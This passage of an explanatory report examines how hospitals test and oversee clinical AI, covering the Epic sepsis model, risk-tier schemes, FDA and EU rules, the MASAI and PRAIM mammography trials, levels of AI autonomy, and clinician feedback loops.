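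A controlled trial compares patients whose clinicians have the AI with similar patients whose clinicians don't. It can show that an accurate, popular system makes no difference. Researchers often randomise whole wards or hospitals, because doctors may apply what they learn from the AI to patients in the comparison group. Kagiyama, Tokodi and colleagues (2025) warn in *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for research on heart imaging, that such learning can also distort trials in which the same clinicians work with the AI and then without it.

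Monitoring after launch can reveal problems that did not exist during the trial, such as those caused by a new laboratory machine, a change in the mix of patients or an update from the vendor. Clinicians' error reports can help, but a successful alert can prevent the event it predicted and so look like a mistake. The silent trial may therefore be a hospital's last chance to measure accuracy without the AI affecting the results.

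Language models are harder to test at every stage, because a discharge summary has no single right answer to compare it with. Experts can grade the drafts, but this is slow, so researchers increasingly use other language models as judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies of this approach. Thirteen involved no human experts, and 36 used models from OpenAI's GPT family as judges. Like the models behind the traffic-light warnings, these judges may share the mistakes they are meant to catch, especially when one GPT model grades another.

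### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from Epic, a company that makes electronic record systems, before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They used records of 38,455 hospital stays, and patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them (about 7%).

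The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, although it issued alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only about 12% of the stays with alerts involved sepsis. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Doctors had recognised many of the cases without its help. In just 183 stays, about one in every 38 with an alert, the model identified a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

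This test used one hospital system's records, and other hospitals could have run something similar before switching the model on. In October 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model and begun recommending that hospitals train it on their own data before using it. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. A model that uses such orders can score well in a retrospective test by detecting cases where a doctor already suspects sepsis, even though an alert at that point gives the doctor no new information.

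### Assigning a risk tier

If every tool went through every stage of testing, hospitals would have little capacity left to test the most dangerous ones. Regulators and ethicists therefore sort tools into risk tiers and call for more testing in the higher tiers. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, published the best-known scheme in 2014. It assigns each tool a category, with IV the highest, based on how serious the patient's condition is and how significant the software's information is to the decision.

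| Patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

Sepsis is a critical condition, so software that diagnoses it falls in category IV. An alert that picks up early signs and prompts a doctor to investigate falls in category III, and software that only gathers relevant facts for the doctor falls in category II. The category depends on the purpose the manufacturer states, so a manufacturer can lower it by claiming a smaller role for the software. But clinicians often accept wrong advice, so software that officially only "informs" a decision may in practice determine it.

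Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu (2025), in *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?*, propose a scheme that hospitals can apply themselves to "black-box" AI, whose reasoning people cannot inspect. The scheme does not require explanations of that reasoning. They argue that doctors already use drugs such as paracetamol without fully understanding how they work, and that AI should be judged on evidence of reliable results.

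Under this scheme, the hospital first asks whether there is a reasonable scientific case for the tool, then looks for practical, ethical and legal obstacles. Finally, it estimates the risk:

risk = probability of harm × severity of harm × uncertainty

Uncertainty is 1 divided by the hospital's confidence in its estimates, where confidence is rated from 0 to 1. Suppose a harm has a 1% probability and a severity of 50 points. At a confidence of 0.5, uncertainty is 2 and the risk is 0.01 × 50 × 2 = 1. If a good trial confirms the estimates and raises confidence to 0.8, the risk falls to about 0.63. Testing can move a tool to a lower risk tier even if the tool itself doesn't change.

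Allen and colleagues also calculate expected benefit by multiplying benefit by uncertainty, so a benefit counts for more when the evidence for it is weaker. A cautious hospital would have to discount uncertain benefits instead.

Allen and colleagues illustrate the scheme with Consent-GPT, a proposed chatbot that would explain an operation to patients in the weeks beforehand and seek their consent. It could give patients more time to ask questions and free clinicians for harder conversations. But it could give false information about complications, miss signs that a patient does not understand or is under pressure, or influence the patient's choice. They rate it as moderate risk.

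The hospital would then need approval from a research ethics committee. At first, staff would evaluate every conversation and the surgeon would review every patient's consent, but later they might check only the difficult cases. The hospital would also compare the chatbot with ordinary consent in a randomised trial or a study that follows patients over time. A high-risk tool, such as AI that selects embryos for fertility treatment, would begin with smaller and more cautious live studies. A minimal-risk tool, such as one that drafts discharge summaries, could go straight into use with monitoring.

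Allen and colleagues deliberately set no numerical boundaries between the tiers, so two hospitals could reasonably put Consent-GPT in different ones. Published schemes also disagree about much more common tools. Under Allen and colleagues' scheme, hospitals could introduce AI that reads diagnostic images without an ethics committee's approval, but would have to monitor and audit it regularly. *The EU AI Act* lists diagnostic imaging as high risk under European law.

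The scheme also lets moderate-risk tools skip some early testing and go directly to a comparative study. A hospital may run a silent trial as part of the technical assessment or rely on evidence from elsewhere. The Toronto trial is a strong argument against skipping local tests. A mismatch in file formats can make a low-risk model fail as easily as a high-risk one, and assessing how much harm an error could do won't reveal the mismatch.

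### American and European rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, in January 2026. Under a 2016 law, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision instead of directing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

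For this last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers name the intended users and patients, list the data the software needs, and describe in plain language how they built and tested it. Clinicians should also see relevant information about the patient, including any missing or unexpected values. In one of the FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It still counts as a device because clinicians cannot see which inputs it used or which factors most influenced its advice, and they are not told enough about the data behind it.

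Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion however well the developer explains it, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA points out that automation bias also increases when people have to act quickly. Software that alerts clinicians to sepsis or stroke, or predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours, is therefore a device. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on some software that predicts such events over a longer period.

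The FDA thus accepts a clinician's ability to check the advice as a reason not to review the software. But clinicians who can check advice may still miss its errors. In Jabbour's trial, a biased model misled clinicians even when a heat map exposed the bias. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis of a recommendation, but it does not ask all developers to show that users catch wrong recommendations.

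Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject their output and stop them. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

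Neither article applies yet, because an amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other products that already have their own EU safety laws, and 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients. Compliance guides written before the change, including *The EU AI Act*, still give August 2026.

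### Does grading by risk improve results?

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025. They linked only 34 (2.5%) to a registered trial and 12 to a published one. In three cases, the trial's main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another substitute. Radiology had 1,059 devices and three registered trials.

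AI devices can reach the market with so few trials because most go through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that a device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, which may itself have little clinical evidence behind it. Regulators can therefore sort devices by risk without requiring evidence that any of them benefits patients.

More than three devices may have been tested on patient outcomes. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links on the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that began after clearance. They also did not search systematically for unregistered studies. Even if there were several times as many trials, the great majority of devices would still be untested on patient outcomes.

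The analysis cannot show whether riskier devices received more testing, because the researchers did not systematically record each device's risk class, its autonomy or how closely doctors supervised it. The FDA's risk classes might not have helped much. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices cleared by 2023, all of them in class II, the middle of three classes, so their testing cannot be compared across classes. Study details were reported for only 368 of the devices, and six of those studies were randomised trials.

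There is some sign in eye care that more autonomous tools face tougher tests. According to *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device*, the autonomous system IDx-DR has evidence from a randomised trial and from use after launch, while several other eye-imaging products have only retrospective studies. This difference doesn't show that patients fared better because of the tougher testing.

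The evidence for individual stages is stronger. In Toronto, the silent trial exposed a fault that the retrospective test had missed, and fixing it restored most of the lost accuracy on the same images. But few researchers have studied silent trials as a method. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* reports that there are no formal guidelines for running them. One of the review's researchers, quoted in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*, warns that a tool that works in one hospital may not work in another. In *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) describe an international group that is developing guidance.

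The case for matching testing to risk still rests on argument. Allen and colleagues reason that staff time is scarce and that hospitals should use it where errors would do the most harm. This is sensible, but they do not compare hospitals that follow their scheme with hospitals that test every tool equally. A direct test would randomise hospitals to one policy or the other, then count the harmful errors that reached patients and the months by which useful tools were delayed.

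Until someone runs such a test, it seems reasonable to vary only the expensive stages of testing by risk. Nearly every tool that affects care should be checked on local data and go through a short silent trial, because these steps reveal faults that have little to do with the tool's risk tier. Risk can then determine which tools also need a controlled trial.

Abulibdeh and colleagues instead propose fixed stages of testing: a retrospective test on diverse data, a study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. A single minimum does not suit every outcome. A trial would need about 13,500 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%. For a complication that affects 30% of patients, 2,000 would be enough to detect the same one-fifth reduction.

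### The cost of delay

Testing can also harm patients if it keeps a useful tool from them. Trials are expensive, and Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may replace the software before one ends. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the requirements for high-risk systems in Europe's AI Act are excessive, and that this year's changes postponed the problem without solving it. The paper *The EU AI Act* cites a survey in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for their new obligations.

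Whether testing before use is worth the delay depends partly on how long a harmful tool would go unnoticed. Suppose a tool will either help ten patients a year or harm ten, and six months of testing would reliably show which. If the tool is helpful, five patients miss the benefit during testing. If it is harmful and nobody would have noticed for three years, testing spares 30 patients. Testing is then worthwhile unless the hospital is already more than 86% sure that the tool helps. If staff would have noticed the harm within three months, testing spares only 2.5 patients, and is worthwhile only if the hospital is less than 33% sure that the tool helps.

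Risk tiers based mainly on severity don't account for how easily staff would notice a harm. A moderate harm that stays hidden, such as one caused by a model that slightly underestimates risk in one group of patients, may justify more testing before launch than a severe harm that staff would spot on the first day.

Hospitals can also test without much delay. Toronto's first silent trial took about five months and did not change anyone's care. For software that changes often, the FDA lets developers agree with it in advance on which updates they will make and how they will check them, so not every update needs a new application.

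A hospital can also use the launch as the trial. In a stepped-wedge trial, one of the designs that Kagiyama and colleagues describe, every ward eventually receives the AI, but in a random order. Researchers compare wards that have it with those still waiting, and adjust for changes over time that affect all wards. A hospital with 12 wards could add one a month. It might need most of that year to train the staff anyway, and it could stop if patients on the first few wards did worse.

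## Does it help to give riskier cases more human review?

Risk can also determine how much human review a system gets once it is in use. Risk tiers for testing apply to a whole tool, but review can vary by patient or action. A radiology department might have two doctors read each suspicious mammogram and one doctor read each of the others. A hospital might let software book appointments unsupervised but require a doctor to approve every prescription.

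The argument for giving riskier cases more review is that reviewers have limited time and some cases need more of it than others. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,300 second readings. If software could pick out the mammograms most likely to benefit from a second reading, radiologists could skip the second reading for most of the others.

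### Scores, thresholds and routes

In a graded system, a model scores each case, and thresholds divide the scores into ranges. Each range has its own level of review, such as no further review, one reader, two readers or a specialist.

The score used to route cases may measure risk, meaning how likely the patient is to have the disease, or uncertainty, meaning how likely the AI is to be wrong. The same case can get more review under one measure and less under the other. A mammogram with an obvious tumour has high risk but low uncertainty, so it would get two readers if routed by risk but might get only one if routed by uncertainty.

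If a programme that reads *N* mammograms twice each switches a share *f* of them to one reading, the total falls from 2*N* readings to *fN* + 2(1 − *f*)*N* = (2 − *f*)*N*. Grading review by risk in this way therefore reduces readings by a fraction *f*/2. The largest possible reduction is 50%, when every mammogram is read only once.

A lower threshold sends more cases to two readers, which takes more time but gives a second reader the chance to detect more of the cancers. The table shows this trade-off for 39,996 Swedish women in a programme that used AI to score mammograms from 1 to 10. The programme used the threshold in the top row, and the other rows apply lower thresholds to the same women. The software failed to score 306 mammograms, which all three rows count as read twice.

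| Scores sent to two readers | Mammograms read twice | Detected cancers in those scores | Fall in readings (*f*/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | 8% | 85% | 46% |
| 9 and 10 | 16% | 95% | 42% |
| 8 to 10 | 24% | 98% | 38% |

Lowering the threshold from 10 to 9 would have required 3,212 more readings, in a group where radiologists had found 23 cancers. If a second reader found 10% more cancers, that would be about two more. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many radiologists the programme has and what else they could do with the time.

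The same threshold can also produce different workloads in different places. The developer of the Swedish software had calibrated it to put about a tenth of mammograms at each score, but 21% scored 1 and only 7% scored 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a similar problem with Google's mammography software. When researchers ran it at 12 British sites without affecting care, they had to recalibrate the threshold because the scores had shifted.

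### The MASAI trial

The Swedish figures come from Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), a randomised trial that provides the best evidence on matching the amount of human review to a case's risk. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or standard double reading without AI.

In the AI group, one radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10. Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the image without the marks. The software labelled roughly the top 1% as extra high risk, and the researchers told radiologists to recall those women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.

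Lång and colleagues first reported a safety check on about 80,000 women. They could have stopped the trial if single reading had cut detection to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group (244 cancers) and 5.1 in the control group (203), a difference just short of statistical significance. They recalled 861 women in the AI group and 817 in the control group, and the AI group required 44.3% fewer readings.

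*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) then reported cancer detection for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the main outcome, interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

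| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms among recalls | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

About 92% of the AI group had one reading, so the formula predicts a 46% fall in readings. The actual fall was 44.2% because the total also includes consensus meetings, where two radiologists reassess difficult cases, and these were about equally common in both groups. Adding two readings for each of the AI group's 2,023 meetings gives an expected total of 61,257, nine more than the researchers counted.

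The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would be acceptable if it led to no more than 20% more interval cancers. The observed rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this difference as a reduction that the trial found, but it could easily be due to chance. The trial still provides good evidence that radiologists can do far fewer readings without a large rise in missed cancers.

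The higher sensitivity also needs careful interpretation, because detecting a harmless cancer raises sensitivity as much as detecting a dangerous one. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers detected at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more detected cancers but only about 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed before the next screening. Some might have been larger by then, so finding them early could help, while others might never have harmed the woman.

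Hernström and colleagues report somewhat reassuring results on this point. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, most of them small and without spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not invaded the surrounding tissue. The AI group had no increase in the lowest grade of the main in situ type. It also had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 cm (38 against 48). Results from later screening rounds would show whether earlier detection leads to fewer advanced cancers.

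### How much of the benefit came from grading?

MASAI's AI group differed from its control group in both the number of readers and the help radiologists got from the software. That help may have increased detection, and the loss of second readings may have slightly reduced it, but the trial measured only the combined effect. A direct test of grading would give all radiologists the same AI help and randomly assign women to graded reading or universal double reading.

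In MASAI, riskier mammograms, those with a score of 10, had two readings, the same number as every mammogram in the control group. The trial therefore supports reducing review of low-risk cases more than it supports adding review of high-risk ones.

Other studies suggest that the AI's help accounts for some of the gain. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes AI-STREAM, a Korean study of screening in which one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The same review describes the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, in which AI replaced one of the two radiologists for every woman. Detection was no worse than with two radiologists, so programmes can save readings without grading cases by risk. The studies are too different to show whether grading is better than replacing one radiologist for every woman.

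ScreenTrustCAD also tested sending mammograms with high AI scores to a consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had passed them as normal. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this outperformed ordinary double reading.

More review helps only if reviewers can reject the AI's false alarms. In MASAI, radiologists recalled 38.9% of the women the software rated extra high risk, despite instructions to recall all but obvious false alarms. The label was still very informative. In the first 80,000 women, 490 mammograms with this label contained 136 of the AI group's 244 detected cancers.

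### PRAIM and the safety net

PRAIM, a much larger German study, used grading differently. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, 260,739 of them in the AI group. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and in the AI group at least one of them used the AI. The software labelled 59% of that group's mammograms "normal" and gave most of the others no label.

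The software also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms. The radiologist read the image without help, and if she judged it normal, an alert prompted her to look again and showed her where. This is a form of cognitive forcing in which the AI interrupts only when its assessment differs strongly from the clinician's.

The safety net covered 3,959 mammograms in the AI group and displayed an alert for 2,233 of them. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 cases, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues state that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, though the other reader might have caught some. Radiologists rejected just over half of the alerts, and only follow-up can show how often they were right to do so.

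After statistical adjustment, radiologists in PRAIM found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when using AI and 5.7 without it, a 17.6% increase, and recalled about the same share of women in both groups. But the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose which viewing software to use for each mammogram and could see the "normal" labels before choosing. Some read the "normal" mammograms with the AI viewer and switched to their old software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the control group.

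The researchers had to adjust their analysis for this. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, so much of the reported advantage depends on the adjustment. They tested the adjustment in several ways and got similar results. Even so, PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI for the size of the benefit, but its safety-net figures show more directly how an alert can change a decision.

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in routine use in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, while radiologists' workload fell by 33.5%. This comparison also lacked random assignment.

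### Deciding when to defer to a clinician

A programme can also train software to decide which cases should go to a human, an approach called learned deferral. An early example is CoDoC, which Google researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. It learns from past cases that include the AI's score, the clinician's opinion and the correct diagnosis. For each range of scores, it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right.

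Deferral depends on whether the clinician is likely to do better than the AI, not just on how unsure the AI is. Suppose that, for middling scores, the AI was right 70% of the time and radiologists 85%. The software would pass those cases to a radiologist. If the AI was right 60% of the time in another score range and radiologists 55%, the software would keep the AI's answer, whereas an ordinary uncertainty threshold would send those cases to a radiologist.

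The CoDoC study tested the system on old records, in which clinicians had seen the full range of patients. In practice, radiologists who received only the deferred cases would see an unusual mixture and might judge those cases differently. The system would also need new data if the staff or the AI changed.

PRAIM comes closest to a prospective test of deferral. Its software labelled mammograms when it was confident they were normal or suspicious, and left the uncertain ones to radiologists. It chose which cases to defer using fixed thresholds rather than a learned comparison with each clinician. Radiologists also read the mammograms labelled normal, so the AI never made the final decision.

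Eisemann and colleagues used the results to estimate what would happen if nobody read the "normal" mammograms. Readings would fall by 56.7% and recalls by 15.0%, while detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, almost the same increase as in the study itself. The 20 cancers that radiologists found among the AI group's "normal" mammograms would go undetected at that screening. The estimate was made after the study and assumes that radiologists would read the remaining mammograms as they had before.

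In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) go further and propose that AI handle some cases alone, according to defined criteria, and support clinicians with the rest. They expect this to perform better than existing ways of combining people and AI, but no trial has yet made that comparison.

### Grading by action

Once software can place orders or contact patients, a hospital also has to decide which actions need approval. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy, from A0 to A4. For a patient who takes insulin, they might look like this:

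| Level | What the software could do |
|---|---|
| A0: informational support | Display recent blood-sugar readings |
| A1: advisory decision support | Suggest a new dose |
| A2: human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order and wait for a doctor's approval |
| A3: bounded delegated action | Change the dose within set limits without asking each time |
| A4: adaptive autonomous management | Manage the dose over time and adapt the plan |

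Liu and Liu emphasise two boundaries: A2, where the software begins to prepare actions that need only a person's approval, and A3, where it can act without approval for each case. They classify each task separately, so one product could be at A1 for diagnosis and A3 for appointment reminders. They also recommend that hospitals suspend or downgrade an action when the conditions for its safe use no longer hold.

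Liu and Liu's viewpoint article applies the levels to documented systems and invented scenarios. These examples show how to classify a system, but not whether doing so makes patients safer. Liu and Liu acknowledge this and call for independent tests of whether different people would assign the same levels, how much work the scheme requires and how it affects care. They also point out that A1 or A2 may remain the right choice.

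Lawmakers are starting to draw similar boundaries. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law that distinguishes three kinds of system: assistive systems; directive systems, which act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the action; and autonomous systems, which act without "meaningful review". Meaningful review requires a licensed clinician to evaluate each output for the individual patient before it reaches them. This definition rules out bulk approval, but it cannot ensure that the clinician notices an error.

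Olawade and colleagues' review instead matches four models of oversight to levels of clinical risk:

| Oversight model | Clinician's role | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Human in command | Makes the decision, with AI only as support | Very high risk, such as intensive care and surgery |
| Verification | Confirms AI output before anyone acts on it | High-risk diagnosis, such as cancer screening |
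| Augmentation | Uses AI analysis when deciding | Moderate risk, such as triage and medication doses |
| Active learning | Gives responses that help refine the AI | Low to moderate risk, such as monitoring alerts |

These models do not form a clear scale from more checking to less. The table puts sepsis scores in intensive care and triage scores in the emergency department under different models, although in both cases a doctor weighs the AI's output and makes the decision. Active learning describes how the software improves, and a hospital could combine it with any of the other models. The table also treats medication doses as moderate risk, although dosing errors can kill patients.

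Olawade and colleagues support the table with examples and references for each model, but do not compare hospitals that match oversight to risk in this way with hospitals that don't. They recommend verification for cancer screening but do not specify how many people should verify each result, which is the question MASAI studied.

Staged autonomy gives software more authority over time. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) describes three levels. The AI first monitors patients and raises alerts, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes limited actions under supervision. It moves up a level only when evidence shows that it is reliable.

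They also propose that inexpensive language models sort incoming cases, stronger models examine the doubtful ones, and humans review only the unresolved or high-stakes cases. This could spare clinicians many false alarms, but each layer can also miss a case that needs attention. If three layers each forward 90% of the dangerous cases they receive, only 73% reach a human. A hospital would need to measure missed cases across the whole chain, since each layer might look acceptable when tested separately.

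*Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* proposes a four-tier scheme that also considers how easily someone can check an output and whether an error would be irreversible. Both additions are useful because a doctor can quickly check a drafted appointment letter against the record and correct it later, but cannot undo an operation. Like the other schemes for grading by action, this one rests on argument. MASAI provides little direct support for any of these schemes because it varied the number of readers and left the final decision with a radiologist throughout.

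### When the AI is confidently wrong

Giving riskier cases more review is dangerous when the AI confidently gives a low risk score to someone who is ill. That patient then gets the least review, from a clinician who may already expect to find nothing. Clinicians often accept an AI's errors even when they review every case, and a low-risk label gives them another reason to do so.

The MASAI researchers used this effect deliberately. They showed radiologists the scores partly to help them recall fewer healthy women from the low-risk group and miss fewer cancers in the high-risk group. But a low score could also make a radiologist dismiss a faint sign of cancer.

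In MASAI's safety analysis, radiologists found only six cancers among the 30,464 low-risk women (scores of 1 to 7), or about one per 5,000 mammograms. This counts only the cancers that one reader noticed after seeing a low score, so some may have been missed. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the same software gave 87–90% of cancers detected at screening a score of 10, but only 45% of interval cancers. More than half of interval cancers could therefore be in the group with one reader. A second reader would not necessarily find them, since many interval cancers are invisible on the earlier mammogram.

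PRAIM allows a comparison of "normal" mammograms read with and without the AI's label, because the software also scored the control group in the background. The figures suggest a possible problem:

| Mammograms that the AI classed as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

At the control group's rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36 cancers instead of 20. They may have looked less carefully because of the label. Their median reading time in the AI viewer was 16 seconds for "normal" mammograms and 30 seconds for those without a label. But the difference in cancers found could be due to chance, since the numbers are small, or to radiologists choosing which mammograms to read with AI. They also recalled slightly more women with "normal" mammograms in the AI group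 (12 per 1,000, against 11 in the control group), which inattention alone would not explain. Even if the label caused them to miss 16 cancers, the safety net led to the diagnosis of 204.

Errors may also be concentrated in one type of disease, which an overall detection rate can hide. In MASAI, radiologists found more cancers overall with AI but fewer invasive lobular cancers (31 with AI and 40 without), which can be hard to see on a mammogram. Hernström and colleagues consider whether the software gives these cancers lower scores, but an earlier study did not support that explanation, and the difference could be due to chance.

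Grading review by risk is much less safe when the score ranks patients poorly. Epic's sepsis model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases in the Michigan test. If a hospital had used the model's alerts to decide which patients nurses should check most often, nurses would have checked those missed patients least.

Sending a random sample of low-risk cases to a second reader is a poor way to audit them when the disease is rare. Suppose radiologists in MASAI had missed six more cancers among the 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7. A second reading of a random 5%, or about 1,500 mammograms, would most likely include none of them. Following all the women through a cancer registry would identify far more of the missed cancers, but only after a year or two. Without a registry, a hospital may need to arrange its own follow-up before it reduces review.

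The MASAI team is now examining its interval cancers in detail. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, the researchers are also running the software on the control group's mammograms. This will let them compare women with similar scores in the two groups to see whether those with low scores had more interval cancers after one AI-supported reading than after two ordinary ones.

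## What does structured feedback from clinicians change?

A clinician who overrides a wrong output protects one patient, but the software may make the same error with the next patient, and another clinician would have to notice it. Structured feedback tells the people who can change the software what went wrong, so that they can try to fix it. In the earlier formula, feedback is meant to raise *p*, the AI's own accuracy, whereas warnings and second readers are meant to raise *o*, the share of wrong outputs that clinicians override.

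### Two directions of feedback

Clinicians can give feedback about the AI to the people who build or run it. They can also receive feedback on how well they have been using it, such as how many of the alerts they dismissed last month were correct. A hospital can have one kind of feedback without the other.

Feedback about the AI comes in several forms:

| Form | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
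| Rating | A thumbs-down on a drafted reply | Doesn't show what was wrong |
| Coded override reason | "Already on antibiotics", chosen from a menu | A busy clinician may choose the first item |
| Correction | A changed dose in a drafted order | May reflect personal style, or be wrong itself |
| Incident report | A written account of an error that reached a patient | Covers only a few errors |

Hospitals can also learn from clinicians' actions without asking them for feedback. Poursoltan and colleagues list edits, acceptances, rejections and later actions as evidence that ordinary review produces. These records cover every case, but someone has to interpret them.

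Coded reasons for dismissing alerts help show what needs fixing, which a simple count of dismissals cannot do. Suppose a doctor dismisses a sepsis alert. If the patient is already on antibiotics, the prediction may be right, and the hospital should change when the alert appears. If a loose cuff produced a false blood-pressure reading, the fault is in the data. If the doctor examined the patient and found no infection, the model may be wrong.

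### One complaint, from report to repair

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a full feedback loop for Hyperscribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts updates to the patient's chart. Canvas Medical makes Hyperscribe and the record system it runs in, funded the study, and employs four of the nine authors.

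In one visit, a patient talked about her father's psychiatric problems and Hyperscribe recorded them as hers. Her clinician reported this in a free-text comment, which users could enter during or after a visit. The project team linked each comment to an investigation record and grouped this one with others about speakers being mixed up.

The team could look for the cause because Hyperscribe can log each of its four stages. It turns audio into a transcript with speaker labels, the transcript into instructions such as adding a diagnosis, each instruction into structured fields, and the fields into a chart entry. The team traced the error to the second stage, where the prompt (the written directions to the language model) was vague about who was speaking. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish patient, clinician and family, and switched to a speech-to-text service that was better at recognising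 speakers.

Before release, the team tests each new version on 823 stored cases to check that a fix has not broken something else. The team released the changes in November 2025. Of the eight comments about confused speakers, two arrived after the fix.

A complete feedback loop would also include a reply to the clinician. Shah and colleagues describe asking users to clarify ambiguous complaints and explaining features to them, but do not mention telling them when a problem had been fixed. Clinicians who never hear back have less reason to report the next error. Someone must also correct the patient's chart, because a new prompt will not do so, and check whether the software made the same mistake in other charts.

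Good logs make it easier to find the other affected charts. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026) describes Scout, a tool for searching and summarising records with reusable tasks. Scout logs the response, citations and feedback for every run of a task, so the health system can identify the affected users when it discovers a defect. Users ran 752 tasks a total of 15,322 times, but only two tasks had completed central review for organisation-wide use. The paper recommends more review for tasks that reach more people, and a way to report errors at the point of use. The study covers only 29 days after system-wide launch, which is little time for defects to appear.

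### What 107 comments changed

Shah and colleagues analysed 107 comments from September to December 2025. They sometimes call all five of their themes "failure" themes, although one is praise. Some comments had more than one theme, so the numbers below add up to more than 107.

| Theme | Comments | Main response |
|---|---|---|
| Poor chart entries, such as one-sentence treatment plans | 42 | New prompts, data format and method of detecting instructions |
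| Praise | 26 | None needed |
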